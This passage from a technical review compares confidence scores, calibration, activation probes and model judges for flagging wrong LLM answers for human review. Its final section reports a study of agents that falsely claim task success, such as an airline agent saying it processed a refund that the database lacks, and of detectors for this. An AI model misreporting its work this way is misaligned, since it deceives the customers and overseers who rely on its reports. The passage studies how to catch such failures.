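The results also depend on whether the 50% flag rate applies to all the items together or to each benchmark separately. Hu found the two results broadly similar, but for OLMo, flagging the least confident half of each benchmark, rather than of all the items together, would lower the error rate among unflagged items from 24.7% to 19.3% and raise error recall from 62% to 70%. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a set of prompts with responses, and its ECE there was 0.446. These confident errors probably come late in a single queue. A separate temperature for each benchmark might move them earlier,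 as it did for Laya's long lists.

The contrast between OLMo and Gemma may also depend on the question's layout. Hu swapped the letters of the two options on three of the benchmarks. In four of the six tests with these two models, the swap changed the more common error from false alarms to misses, or the reverse. A different layout would thus give both models different errors to detect.

### Eight scores for one automation gate

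Content moderation has only two possible labels. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) studies free-text answers in a workflow with an automation gate. The gate lets software act on answers that score at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a person.

The answers came from Gemma 2 2B, a model with two billion parameters. Of the 10,705 test questions, 98.5% were from SQuAD, where the answer is a short span of a given passage, and the rest from TruthfulQA. An automatic grader accepted 81% of the answers as correct. Alves and Vermeersch compared eight scores:

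- a linear probe on the activations in the model's last layer
- three "metamodels", classifiers that predict correctness from the text of the passage, question and answer
- the average token probability of the answer (a geometric mean)
- the probability that Laya gives when asked whether the answer is correct
- a judgement by the same Gemma model in a separate call
- the confidence Gemma states along with its answer

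The probe and the metamodels were trained on about 88,000 other graded answers, nearly all from SQuAD. The other scores needed no training. Alves and Vermeersch then recalibrated all eight scores with Platt scaling, using separate answers to fit and test the curve. The table omits two metamodels, which did about as well as the third at a 90% target. Its last two columns show the share of answers that could pass the gate with 90% or 95% of them correct.

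| Score | AUROC | ECE before | Brier score after | Pass at 90% target | Pass at 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Metamodel (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |

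Before recalibration, the three scores with the lowest AUROC had the lowest ECE. Platt scaling reduced every ECE to 0.020 or less, but the Brier scores still ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Because almost no calibration error remained, these differences come from resolution. A constant score equal to the overall accuracy would get a Brier score of 0.16, so recalibrated stated confidence was only slightly more informative than no score.

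Even with equal Brier scores, two methods can let very different shares of answers through a gate. Laya and the judge both had a Brier score of 0.13 after recalibration, but at the 90% target, the gate let through more than half of the answers with Laya's scores and almost none with the judge's. The judge used only 13 distinct values for all 10,705 answers and gave nearly all the answers the same value.

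Alves and Vermeersch chose the thresholds on the same answers they used to measure these shares. When they chose them on nine tenths of the answers and tested on the remaining tenth, the probe's results hardly changed. But one metamodel's threshold for 97% accuracy gave only 94.2% on new answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended rate.

The token probability result depends on which tokens are averaged. Gemma's output also included formatting and a longer explanation, and averaging over the whole output lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.64.

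Employees of the consulting company that funded the study tested one small model, mostly on one dataset. A larger judge might do much better than a two-billion-parameter model grading itself. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions alone, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. The result that seems likely to hold elsewhere is that equally well-calibrated scores can differ greatly in how many answers they let through.

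### Why recalibration can seem to catch more errors

Many deployed gates use a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. Recalibrating the scores without changing the threshold usually changes the number of flagged answers. Suppose an overconfident model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 150 wrong. Temperature scaling with $T=2$ makes its scores almost perfectly calibrated.

| Original score | Score at T = 2 | Answers | Wrong |
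|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 500 | 45 |
| 0.97 | 0.85 | 300 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 200 | 60 |

With the original scores, a gate at 0.9 flags only the 200 answers in the last row. Scaling lowers the scores of the 300 answers at 0.97 to 0.85, so the same gate flags them too.

| Gate | Flag rate | Errors caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the original scores | 20% | 60 (40%) | 30% |
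| 0.9 on the new scores | 50% | 105 (70%) | 21% |
| 0.75 on the new scores | 20% | 60 (40%) | 30% |
| 0.988 on the original scores | 50% | 105 (70%) | 21% |

With the gate fixed at 0.9, error recall rises from 40% to 70% after recalibration because the reviewer checks 500 answers instead of 200. Raising the gate on the original scores to 0.988 would have had the same effect. Scaling turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75, so a gate at 0.75 on the new scores flags exactly the answers that the 0.9 gate flagged before.

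Laya's answers on long lists of options are a real example. Before the recalibration in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a 0.9 gate would have let through more than half of these answers. Afterwards, only about one in ten scored above 0.93. Scaling also changed the order of the answers, so a before-and-after comparison at 0.9 would mix the effect of the new order with the effect of lower scores.

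Recalibrating an underconfident score has the opposite effect. It raises the scores, so a fixed gate flags fewer answers and error detection seems to get worse. This would happen to the probe in the gated-automation study, which was underconfident. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *VERDICT*, where they scored the values that Google's Gemini 3 Flash extracted from business documents. On one set of registration forms, 86% of the values were correct, but a gate at 0.80 let through only 16% of all values. It flagged the other 84%, which is largely why it caught about 99% of the wrong ones.

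In eight tests on unfamiliar documents, Harikrishnan and colleagues fitted one temperature to 100 graded fields, and the ECE fell every time, by 0.004 to 0.159. This leaves coverage unchanged only if the threshold moves with the scores, though they state that coverage is unchanged at a fixed threshold. They also point out that anyone with those 100 grades could get the same result by adjusting the threshold instead.

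### Comparing methods at one threshold

Comparing different methods at a shared threshold is just as misleading. The next table shows the results of applying a threshold of 0.5 to the scores in the gated-automation study, before recalibration. The figures are calculated from the published accuracy and the shares of right and wrong answers that each method let through.

| Score | Flag rate | Error recall | Precision |
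|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 35% | 82% | 45% |
| Token probability | 21% | 56% | 51% |
| Gemma as judge | 13% | 40% | 62% |
| Laya | 8% | 30% | about 70% |
| Stated confidence | 2% | 9% | above 80% |

The probe has the highest error recall and stated confidence has the highest precision, but both rankings follow from the methods' flag rates. A method that flags more answers tends to catch more errors, while one that flags very few may flag only the most obvious errors.

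A fairer comparison uses the probe's threshold for the 90% accuracy target, where it flags 14.5% of the answers and catches about 56% of the errors. The judge flags 13% and catches 40%. Even if the judge flagged another 2% of the answers and all of them were wrong, it would catch only about half of the errors. Token probability has to flag 21% of the answers to match the probe's 56%.

Fixing the accuracy of the unflagged answers doesn't equalise the workload either. At the 95% target, the random forest catches about 94% of the errors and the probe about 84%. The random forest catches more because it flags 77% of the answers, twice as many as the probe. Only 24% of the answers it flags are wrong, not far above the 19% that random review would find.

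The flag rate also moves when the questions change. Alves and Vermeersch applied the probe and its 0.5 threshold to six new question-answering datasets. On a dataset of short factual questions, the published figures imply that the probe flagged about 18% of the answers and caught 73% of the errors. On a set of textbook questions, it flagged about 85% and caught 96%. Its error recall was higher on the textbook questions, but its AUROC was lower (0.82 against 0.90).

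The same problem appears outside language models. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested rules for sending uncertain pixels to a person after a network has traced the blood vessels in a retinal image. With one measure of uncertainty, a global threshold flagged 13.2% of the pixels and caught about 61% of the errors. Flagging the most uncertain 25% of each image caught about 85%. Maganti attributes the improvement to the choice of rule, but the second rule also flagged almost twice as many pixels. With another measure of uncertainty, the per-image rule caught more errors while flagging fewer pixels, so some of the improvement may come from the rule itself. Measuring that effect would require comparing the two rules at the same overall flag rate.

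A gate that handles answers one at a time needs a threshold. It can hold the flag rate at 20% by setting the threshold at the score that 20% of recent answers fell below, and updating it as the scores drift. This requires no graded answers and works equally well with calibrated and uncalibrated scores, as long as not too many answers have the same score.

### What calibration is good for

Calibration becomes useful when the number of reviews isn't fixed in advance. Suppose a review costs $C_r$ and always catches the error if there is one, while an error that gets through costs $C_e$. Reviewing an answer with a calibrated score of $s$ is then worthwhile when

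$$(1-s)\,C_e>C_r,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s<1-\frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

If a review costs 2 dollars and a missed error costs 20, answers with a confidence score below 0.9 should be flagged for review. With the scaled scores in the example above, this threshold flags 500 answers. The reviews cost 1,000 dollars and the 45 missed errors cost 900, for a total of 1,900. With the original scores, the same threshold flags 200 answers and misses 90 errors, for a total of 2,200. Reviewing everything would cost 2,000. Recalibration saves money here because more answers get reviewed, but it doesn't help choose which answers to review if there is only time for 200.

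A tolerated error rate can also set the threshold, which then depends on whether the limit applies to each unflagged answer or to their average. With a calibrated score, a gate at 0.9 keeps the chance of error at or below 10% for every unflagged answer. If only the average has to stay below 12%, the gate in the example can drop to 0.75, where 90 of the 800 unflagged answers (11.25%) are wrong.

Calibrated scores can also be used to estimate how many errors still go out, by summing $1-s$ as in the recall formula. For those 800 unflagged answers, the original scores give an estimate of 14 errors and the scaled scores give about 90, which is the actual number.

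In content moderation, the two kinds of error often have different costs. Hu compares models by

$$R=(1-\pi)\,FA+\pi\lambda\,Miss,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of content that is harmful, $FA$ the share of harmless content marked as unsafe, $Miss$ the share of harmful content left alone, and $\lambda$ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With equal costs and half of the content harmful, Qwen2.5-32B has a cost of 0.14 and OLMo 0.32. If only 5% is harmful, OLMo becomes the cheaper of the two, at 0.12 against 0.18, because it rarely marks harmless content as unsafe.

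This formula needs only error rates. With calibrated probabilities, the same comparison can be made for a single item. If $q$ is the probability that an item is harmful, marking it as unsafe has the lower expected loss when $q>1/(1+\lambda)$. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm ($\lambda=10$), that means marking every item with a probability above about 9%.

Such probabilities are valid only for the mix of content used to fit them, and half of Hu's items were harmful. Suppose that only 5% of the content on a real platform is harmful, but that harmful and harmless items otherwise look like those in the benchmark. Correcting for this means dividing the odds that an item is harmful by 19. An item with a 90% probability of being harmful drops to 32%, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, its label changes to safe, with a confidence of 0.68. An item with a 10% probability drops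 to 0.6%, and the confidence that it is safe rises from 0.90 to 0.994. The two items tied in the review queue before the correction, but now the first comes well ahead of the second. Dividing the odds has the same effect as the intercept on a yes/no score described earlier.

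## Financial questions: errors the model repeats every time

Even leading models assign high confidence scores to many of their wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one flagship model from each of six laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and Zhipu) on questions about financial documents. In one condition, the models assigned a confidence of 80 or higher out of 100 to 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%).

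In that condition, which Sánchez calls "buried", the model had to search a full folder of invented credit memos, committee minutes and company reports, most of them irrelevant to the question. Each model answered only 41 questions, three times each, so the 167 errors include many repeats. The scoring gave no credit for declining to answer. Anthropic's model used up its search budget on 55% of the questions and OpenAI's on 20%. In those cases, they had to answer with what they had found.

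The search doesn't seem to explain the high confidence. The published tables imply that when the folder held only the relevant documents, the model gave 101 wrong answers, 92 of them (91%) with a confidence of 80 or higher. Grading matters more, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or higher in the buried condition falls from 72% to about 50%.

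Stated confidence still carried some information, since 97% of the correct answers in the buried condition were also at 80 or above. Checking every answer below 80 would cover 9% of the answers and catch 28% of the errors, about three times as many as a random review of the same size. Results varied widely by model. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, this cutoff flags 19% of the answers and catches 53% of the errors. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, it flags two of 123 answers and catches two of 26 errors.

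### Why agreement misses repeated errors

When a model states high confidence in nearly everything, agreement among repeated samples can replace its stated confidence as the score. This helps detect errors that appear in only some samples, but an error that appears in every sample gets the maximum score.

If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that eight new samples all repeat it is $p^8$, which is 43% for $p=0.90$ and 92% for $p=0.99$. With 32 samples, the second figure falls only to 72%. Extra samples would also produce disagreement on some correct answers, so they improve the ranking only if the model repeats its correct answers more consistently than its wrong ones.

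Recalibration can't help with these errors, because every unanimous answer starts with a score of 1 and so gets the same new score. This is an extreme case of what Dey and colleagues call score insufficiency.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured how often this happens on financial questions. FinQA contains questions that financial analysts wrote about the filings of large US companies, and many need multi-step arithmetic. TAT-QA has shorter questions about tables in annual reports. Wang tested three open-weight models with eight or nine billion parameters on about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA.

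Each model reasoned step by step and gave a number. For this main answer, it always chose the most probable next token. Wang then sampled eight more answers at random and counted the main answer as confident if all eight matched it. The grader accepted numbers within 2% of the reference and allowed for differences of scale, such as 0.12 for 12%, but never accepted a wrong sign. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the grades are wrong.

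The table gives the results for FinQA. "Unanimous" means that all eight samples matched the main answer.

| Model | Error rate, all answers | Unanimous answers | Error rate, unanimous answers | Share of all errors that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 82% | 23% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 72% | 20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 36% | 15% | 13% |

Perfect recalibration would change the score of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers from 1.00 to 0.77. That value is right on average, but 1,137 errors would still have the same score as about 3,900 correct answers. A reviewer with time to check 20% of the answers would first check the 18% that weren't unanimous, then pick at random from the rest. This method would catch about 40% of the errors and requires eight extra runs of the model per question.

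Agreement worked much better for Llama-3.1-8B, which repeated few of its errors. Agreement's AUROC over all FinQA answers was 0.820, the highest of any single signal Wang tested on that model. Agreement can therefore become less useful when a model answers more consistently, if its errors become consistent too.

Asking models from different companies may not solve the problem either. In the buried condition, the six models Sánchez tested tended to fail on the same questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by four or more of the six. The provisional regrading reduces this to 14%, so the size of the overlap is very uncertain. Both figures count failures on the same question, even when the models gave different wrong answers.

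### Training a probe on financial answers

To find the errors that agreement misses, Wang trained a probe on each model's residual stream. This is the vector of numbers that a model holds for each token, and every layer adds to it. Wang took the vectors two thirds of the way through the layers and averaged them over all the tokens the model generated, including its reasoning. A logistic regression then turned the average into a score:

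$$\bar h=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}h_t,\qquad m=\sigma(w^\top\bar h+b).$$

Here $T$ is the set of generated tokens, $h_t$ is the vector at token $t$, and training sets the weights $w$ and intercept $b$. Each answer was labeled right or wrong, whether or not it was unanimous. Wang trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, rotating the parts so that every answer was scored by a probe that hadn't been trained on it. All questions about one document stayed in the same part. Splitting them across parts raised AUROC by as much as 0.03, presumably because the probe could learn which documents caused errors.

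The comparison signals all come from the model's output and take little compute. Three use token probabilities. The fourth, P(True), comes from showing the model its answer in a new prompt and asking whether it is true. Wang also trained a classifier on all four signals, using the same graded answers as the probe. This makes the comparison fairer, because the individual signals aren't trained on graded answers.

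Among the unanimous answers, the results were as follows.

| Questions and model | Best single output signal (AUROC) | Combined output signals (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.708 |
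| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.684 |

The probe's lead on FinQA is well established, and it held up when Wang regraded the answers more strictly. On TAT-QA, each model had only 44 to 74 unanimous errors, and for two of the three models the probe's lead over the best single signal could be due to chance.

Self-assessment might be weak partly because models are biased towards their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models an answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own. Presenting answers as the user's improved calibration, but the study didn't measure ranking. If the change lowers every score by a similar amount, the reviewer still checks the same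 answers. Wang's version of P(True) already used a new prompt, so this bias may explain little of its weakness there.

### What a reviewer would catch

Wang ranked all the answers by each signal and counted the errors among the lowest-scoring 20%, because AUROC among unanimous answers doesn't show how many errors a reviewer should expect when the queue contains every answer. The table gives the error recall for Qwen3-8B on FinQA. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the share of errors that were unanimous, which was 62%.

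| Signal | All errors | Unanimous errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 37% | 23% | about 60% |
| Combined output signals | 38% | 25% | about 59% |
| Probe | 45% | 40% | about 53% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, about 300 of them wrong, and the reviewer checks 200. The reviewer would find about 135 errors using the probe, about 111 using P(True) and about 60 by choosing at random. With a perfect ranking, the reviewer would find 200, or 67% of the errors.

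The probe outperformed the output signals only on the repeated errors and did slightly worse on the others. This suggests using both, and Wang tried selecting some of the answers for review by lowest combined output score and the rest by lowest probe score. At a 20% flag rate, this added 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points of recall, too little to distinguish from chance.

How much the probe helps also depends on the model. For Gemma-2-9B, it caught 44% of all errors, compared with 38% for the combined output signals. For Llama-3.1-8B, both caught 38%. The probe caught more of Llama's unanimous errors (26%, compared with 11% for the output signals), but these made up only 13% of Llama's errors.

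Wang also sorted the FinQA errors by type, using the reference calculation for each question. Each range in the table covers all three models, or two if the third had too few errors of that type.

| Type of unanimous error | Share of unanimous errors | AUROC, probe | AUROC, combined output signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (right figures, wrong result) | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection (a needed figure is missing) | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
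| Wrong sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Wrong scale | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| No answer given | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

The probe had its largest advantage on computation and sign errors, where the output signals were close to chance. It detected selection errors about as well as it detected those, but its advantage was smaller because the output signals did better on selection errors than on the other two types. The probe and the output signals both easily detected replies such as "the filing does not provide this figure", and excluding these replies hardly changed the probe's overall lead.

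Running the probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations, while P(True) requires another pass through the model. But the probe requires access to the activations, which users don't have for most models sold through an online interface.

A new task also needs a new probe. When Wang trained a probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe usually ranked answers worse than the output signals, which need no access to activations. A bank that trains a probe on questions about annual reports can't assume it will work on loan applications.

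### Does the probe detect errors or hard questions?

A probe can predict wrong answers without detecting any mistake. If the model tends to get long questions about complicated tables wrong, a probe that responds to length and complexity will rank answers better than chance. Such a probe would still help a reviewer, but a simple classifier that reads the text might work as well.

Wang's controls suggest that such cues account for part of the result. A probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random parameters reached an AUROC of 0.625 on a set of 800 FinQA questions. The random copy had learned nothing, so its activations could reflect only features of the text. The right baseline for judging a probe is therefore closer to 0.63 than to 0.5. The ordinary probe reached 0.786 over all FinQA answers, so training the model did add useful information.

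Wang also trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Among unanimous FinQA answers, this probe had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73. A probe that also used the answer scored 0.04 higher for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and almost the same for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the probe's advantage over the output signals therefore comes from information available before the model makes the mistake. The probe could be detecting questions that are hard in general, or the kinds of question that this particular model gets wrong.

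Reading the answer helped more with errors the model didn't repeat. At a 20% flag rate, the early probe caught about 38% of each kind of error for Qwen3-8B, while the full probe caught 40% of the repeated errors and about 53% of the others. An early probe also can't rank two answers to the same question, since it gives both the same score.

Wang didn't compare the probe with a classifier that reads the question and answer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues made a similar comparison for mathematics in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026). They collected 144,000 attempts at hard problems from each of two Qwen3 models, one with four billion parameters and one with eight billion, and trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was correct. They compared it with a baseline that used eleven features of the written reasoning, including the number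 and length of sentences, the position of the final answer, and how often the model checked its work or backtracked.

| Predictor of a correct final answer | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Eleven text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe, after removing the effect of length, difficulty and similar variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |

The authors decided before the test that a probe must beat the best text-based method by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the activations. The probe's lead was smaller than that for both models, though still larger than chance would explain. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. So the probe seems to contain information that the text features miss, but much less than its AUROC of 0.81 suggests. In the gated-automation study described earlier, the probe had a larger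 lead over classifiers that read the text, at 0.88 to 0.80. The gap probably depends on the task and on how good the text classifier is.

Subhnil and colleagues also found that their probe was worst at detecting persistent errors. They restarted the model from several points in each wrong attempt and counted how often it reached the correct answer. The model almost never solved some problems, even from the beginning. On these problems, the probe for the 8B model gave 80% of the wrong attempts at least an even chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the wrong attempts that could still have been rescued late in the reasoning. A model that never solves a problem may give a different wrong answer each time, so these errors aren't exactly the same as Wang's repeated errors. But Wang's probe also caught a smaller share of repeated errors than of other errors, for all three models.

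How a probe is trained may be part of the reason. The probe tended to score attempts ruined by a single step higher than attempts that could still have been rescued. Another probe, which used the same activations but was trained on the success rates of the restarts, reversed this order. The two probes also differed in several other ways, so it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal.

A probe that detects the mistake itself might be expected to show where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to find the step after which the 4B model could no longer recover. The predictions were within two steps of that point in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for always guessing about three quarters of the way through the reasoning. The labels came from small numbers of restarts and may be too noisy to allow a better score, so this is only weak evidence that the activations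 don't contain the location.

In another experiment, probes detected errors almost perfectly but couldn't predict whether those errors would make the model fail. For *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In altered copies, they replaced the correct result of one step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by ten, and had the model continue from there. They tested four small models, one of them also with extended reasoning switched on. The probes separated altered from unaltered problems with AUROCs above 0.98. But when the same probes' scores were used to predict which altered problems the model would fail because of the error, the AUROCs were only 0.47 to 0.53.

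Such a probe would put nearly all the altered problems at the front of a reviewer's queue but in no useful order. The activations may still contain information about the final answer, because Goel and colleagues trained their probes to detect altered steps, whereas Wang trained on whether the final answer was correct. Goel and colleagues' results are also harder to interpret because they count a problem as a failure only if the model solved the unaltered copy. This groups problems the model got wrong both times with those it solved despite the error. The models solved fewer than a third of the unaltered problems, so this mixed group contains most of the cases.

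Surface cues may also partly explain the near-perfect detection. A probe on the average of the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already reached about 0.91. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the average including tokens that come after the error. But at this stage each vector depends only on its own token, so the probe must have picked up cues such as unusual numbers or units. These cues probably don't fully explain the detection, because probes trained on four types of error still detected the fifth with AUROCs of at least 0.916, even when the fifth type only added 1 to a result.

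## Model judges and agents that falsely report success: comparisons at equal flag rates

A judge is a model asked whether an answer is correct, as Wang's models were for P(True). Its verdicts can be used to choose which answers a person checks. Gulati and Wunder (2026) compared judges with probes in *Auditing the Judge*, sending the same number of answers to review under each method.

### A judge and a probe on mathematics problems

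Three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Each model then read its own solution in a new prompt and gave a verdict of yes or no. The judge's score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

$$p_{yes}=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

The yes-or-no verdict alone would be a much weaker score than the probability. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.873 with the probability and 0.582 with the verdict. Of the 1,319 probabilities, 1,260 were within 0.02 of zero or one, and there were only 137 distinct values. But the largest group of ties had 58 answers, and only two answers were tied at the cutoff for a 5% flag rate, so ties barely affected which answers went to review. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals would have created much larger groups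 of ties.

The probe used activations from the same judging prompt, taken just before the model gave its verdict. Gulati and Wunder trained one probe for each model and problem set, on about 7,000 graded answers. The last column of the table gives the highest possible error recall, which is the flag rate divided by the error rate.

| Model and problems | Error rate | AUROC, judge | AUROC, probe | Recall at 5%, judge | Recall at 5%, probe | Ceiling |
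|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

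At a 5% flag rate, the probe found more errors than the judge in all six combinations of model and dataset, and every paired interval (the uncertainty range for the difference between two methods on the same answers) excluded zero. The smaller leads are more impressive given that the flag rate limits how many errors any method can catch. For Llama on MATH, the probe caught only two percentage points more of the model's errors, but nearly all of the 223 answers it flagged were wrong, compared with about 177 of those the judge flagged. For Gemma on GSM8K, the probe's 22-point lead amounts to 18 errors, because the model made only 80.

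The probe's advantage was less certain at higher flag rates. At 10%, the probe was still ahead in all six estimates, but only four of the paired intervals excluded zero. At 20%, its lead on GSM8K had nearly disappeared for Gemma and Qwen. These two models got only 6% to 8% of the problems wrong, so flagging 20% of their answers can include every error and many correct answers. A ranking therefore doesn't have to be as precise to catch most of the errors.

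### Why AUROC can hide the difference

For Qwen on GSM8K, the judge's AUROC was slightly higher than the probe's, though the gap could be due to chance. But at a 5% flag rate, the probe found 43 of the 107 errors and the judge found 33. This can happen because AUROC is, in effect, an average of error recall over every possible flag rate, as Gulati and Wunder prove.

Let $R$ be the share of wrong answers flagged at flag rate $f$, and $C$ the share of correct answers flagged. With error rate $e$, the flag rate is

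$$f=e\,R+(1-e)\,C.$$

As the reviewer works through the whole queue, $R$ and $C$ both rise from 0 to 1. The average of $R$ over all flag rates is therefore

$$\int_0^1 R\,df=e\int_0^1 R\,dR+(1-e)\int_0^1 R\,dC=\frac e2+(1-e)\,AUROC,$$

because the area under $R$ plotted against $C$ is the AUROC. For Qwen on GSM8K, this average is 84.3% for the judge and 82.9% for the probe. Flag rates up to 5% make up only a twentieth of the average, while flag rates above 50%, which few reviewers could afford, make up half.

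An invented example shows a complete reversal. A model gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong. Ranking X puts the wrong answers in places 1–5 and 41–45 of the review queue, and ranking Y puts them in places 6–15.

| | Ranking X | Ranking Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Errors found in 5 checks | 5 | 0 |
| Errors found in 10 checks | 5 | 5 |
| Errors found in 15 checks | 5 | 10 |
| Errors found in 45 checks | 10 | 10 |

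Ranking Y has the higher AUROC because only five correct answers come before its errors, while 35 come between X's two groups of errors. A reviewer with time for five checks finds half of the errors with X and none with Y. Beyond ten checks, Y finds more errors until X catches up at 45.

### How much of the probe's lead comes from its training

Each probe needed thousands of graded answers and the judge needed none, so part of the probe's lead may come from training rather than from the activations. Gulati and Wunder also trained a classifier on seven surface features of the written solution, such as its length and the number of digits. For Llama, even this classifier had a higher AUROC than the judge (0.72 against 0.70 on GSM8K and 0.78 against 0.70 on MATH). The probe did better still on both, so the activations seem to have helped. A fairer test would use a classifier trained on the judge's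 probability and other output signals, as Wang did with financial questions.

The probes also transferred poorly. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one problem set and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and in five of six cases it ranked answers worse than the untrained judge. On MATH, the models also ran at lower numerical precision and had a higher limit on answer length, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these settings from each other or from the effect of changing the problems.

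The comparison also excludes answers that hit the length limit, including 534 of Llama's 5,000 on MATH. A real queue would contain them, but a simple rule for truncated answers, like the one Dey and colleagues found, could catch them without a judge or a probe.

### Agents that report success without achieving it

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by changing a booking in an airline's database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, where an agent reports that it has completed a task although the records show that it hasn't. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no such refund.

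The main data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program checks whether the database ends up in the required state. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight model families, of which 1,730 failed. Text patterns sorted the failed runs by their final message:

- 616 false successes, with phrases such as "has been processed"
- 753 honest failures, with phrases such as "I'm unable to"
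- 361 unclear cases

A person checked 200 of the false successes and honest failures and agreed with the patterns' labels on 91.5% of them. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking. False successes are confident wrong answers in a broad sense, identified by the wording of the final message instead of a confidence cutoff.

Advani's detector scores a run using only the words and two-word phrases in its text, with a set of decision trees trained on runs labelled as true or false successes. For comparison, five language models judged whether the agent had completed its task, each with several prompts. The highest AUROC among the judges was 0.640, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's final message. With that message included, its AUROC was 0.576.

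The table gives the published results, with 95% intervals for recall. Recall here is the share of false successes flagged.

| Flag rate | Detector, recall | Detector, precision | Judge, recall | Judge, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% (43–59) | 72% | 6% (3–10) | 56% |
| 10% | 72% (63–80) | 50% | 13% (8–17) | 58% |
| 20% | 89% (82–95) | 31% | 25% (18–31) | 55% |

### Equal flag rates on unequal samples

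The judge has lower recall than the detector at a 10% flag rate but higher precision. This is impossible if both methods flag the same share of the same runs, because recall then equals precision times a fixed number. Rearranging that identity gives the error rate behind each row:

$$e=\frac{\text{precision}\times f}{\text{recall}}.$$

For the detector, the three rows give false-success rates of 7.1%, 6.9% and 7.0%. These match the rate in the full data after removing honest failures and unclear cases, which leaves 616 false successes in 8,762 runs. Flagging 5% of runs can therefore catch at most $0.05/0.07$, or about 71%, of the false successes. The detector's recall of 51% is nearly three quarters of that maximum.

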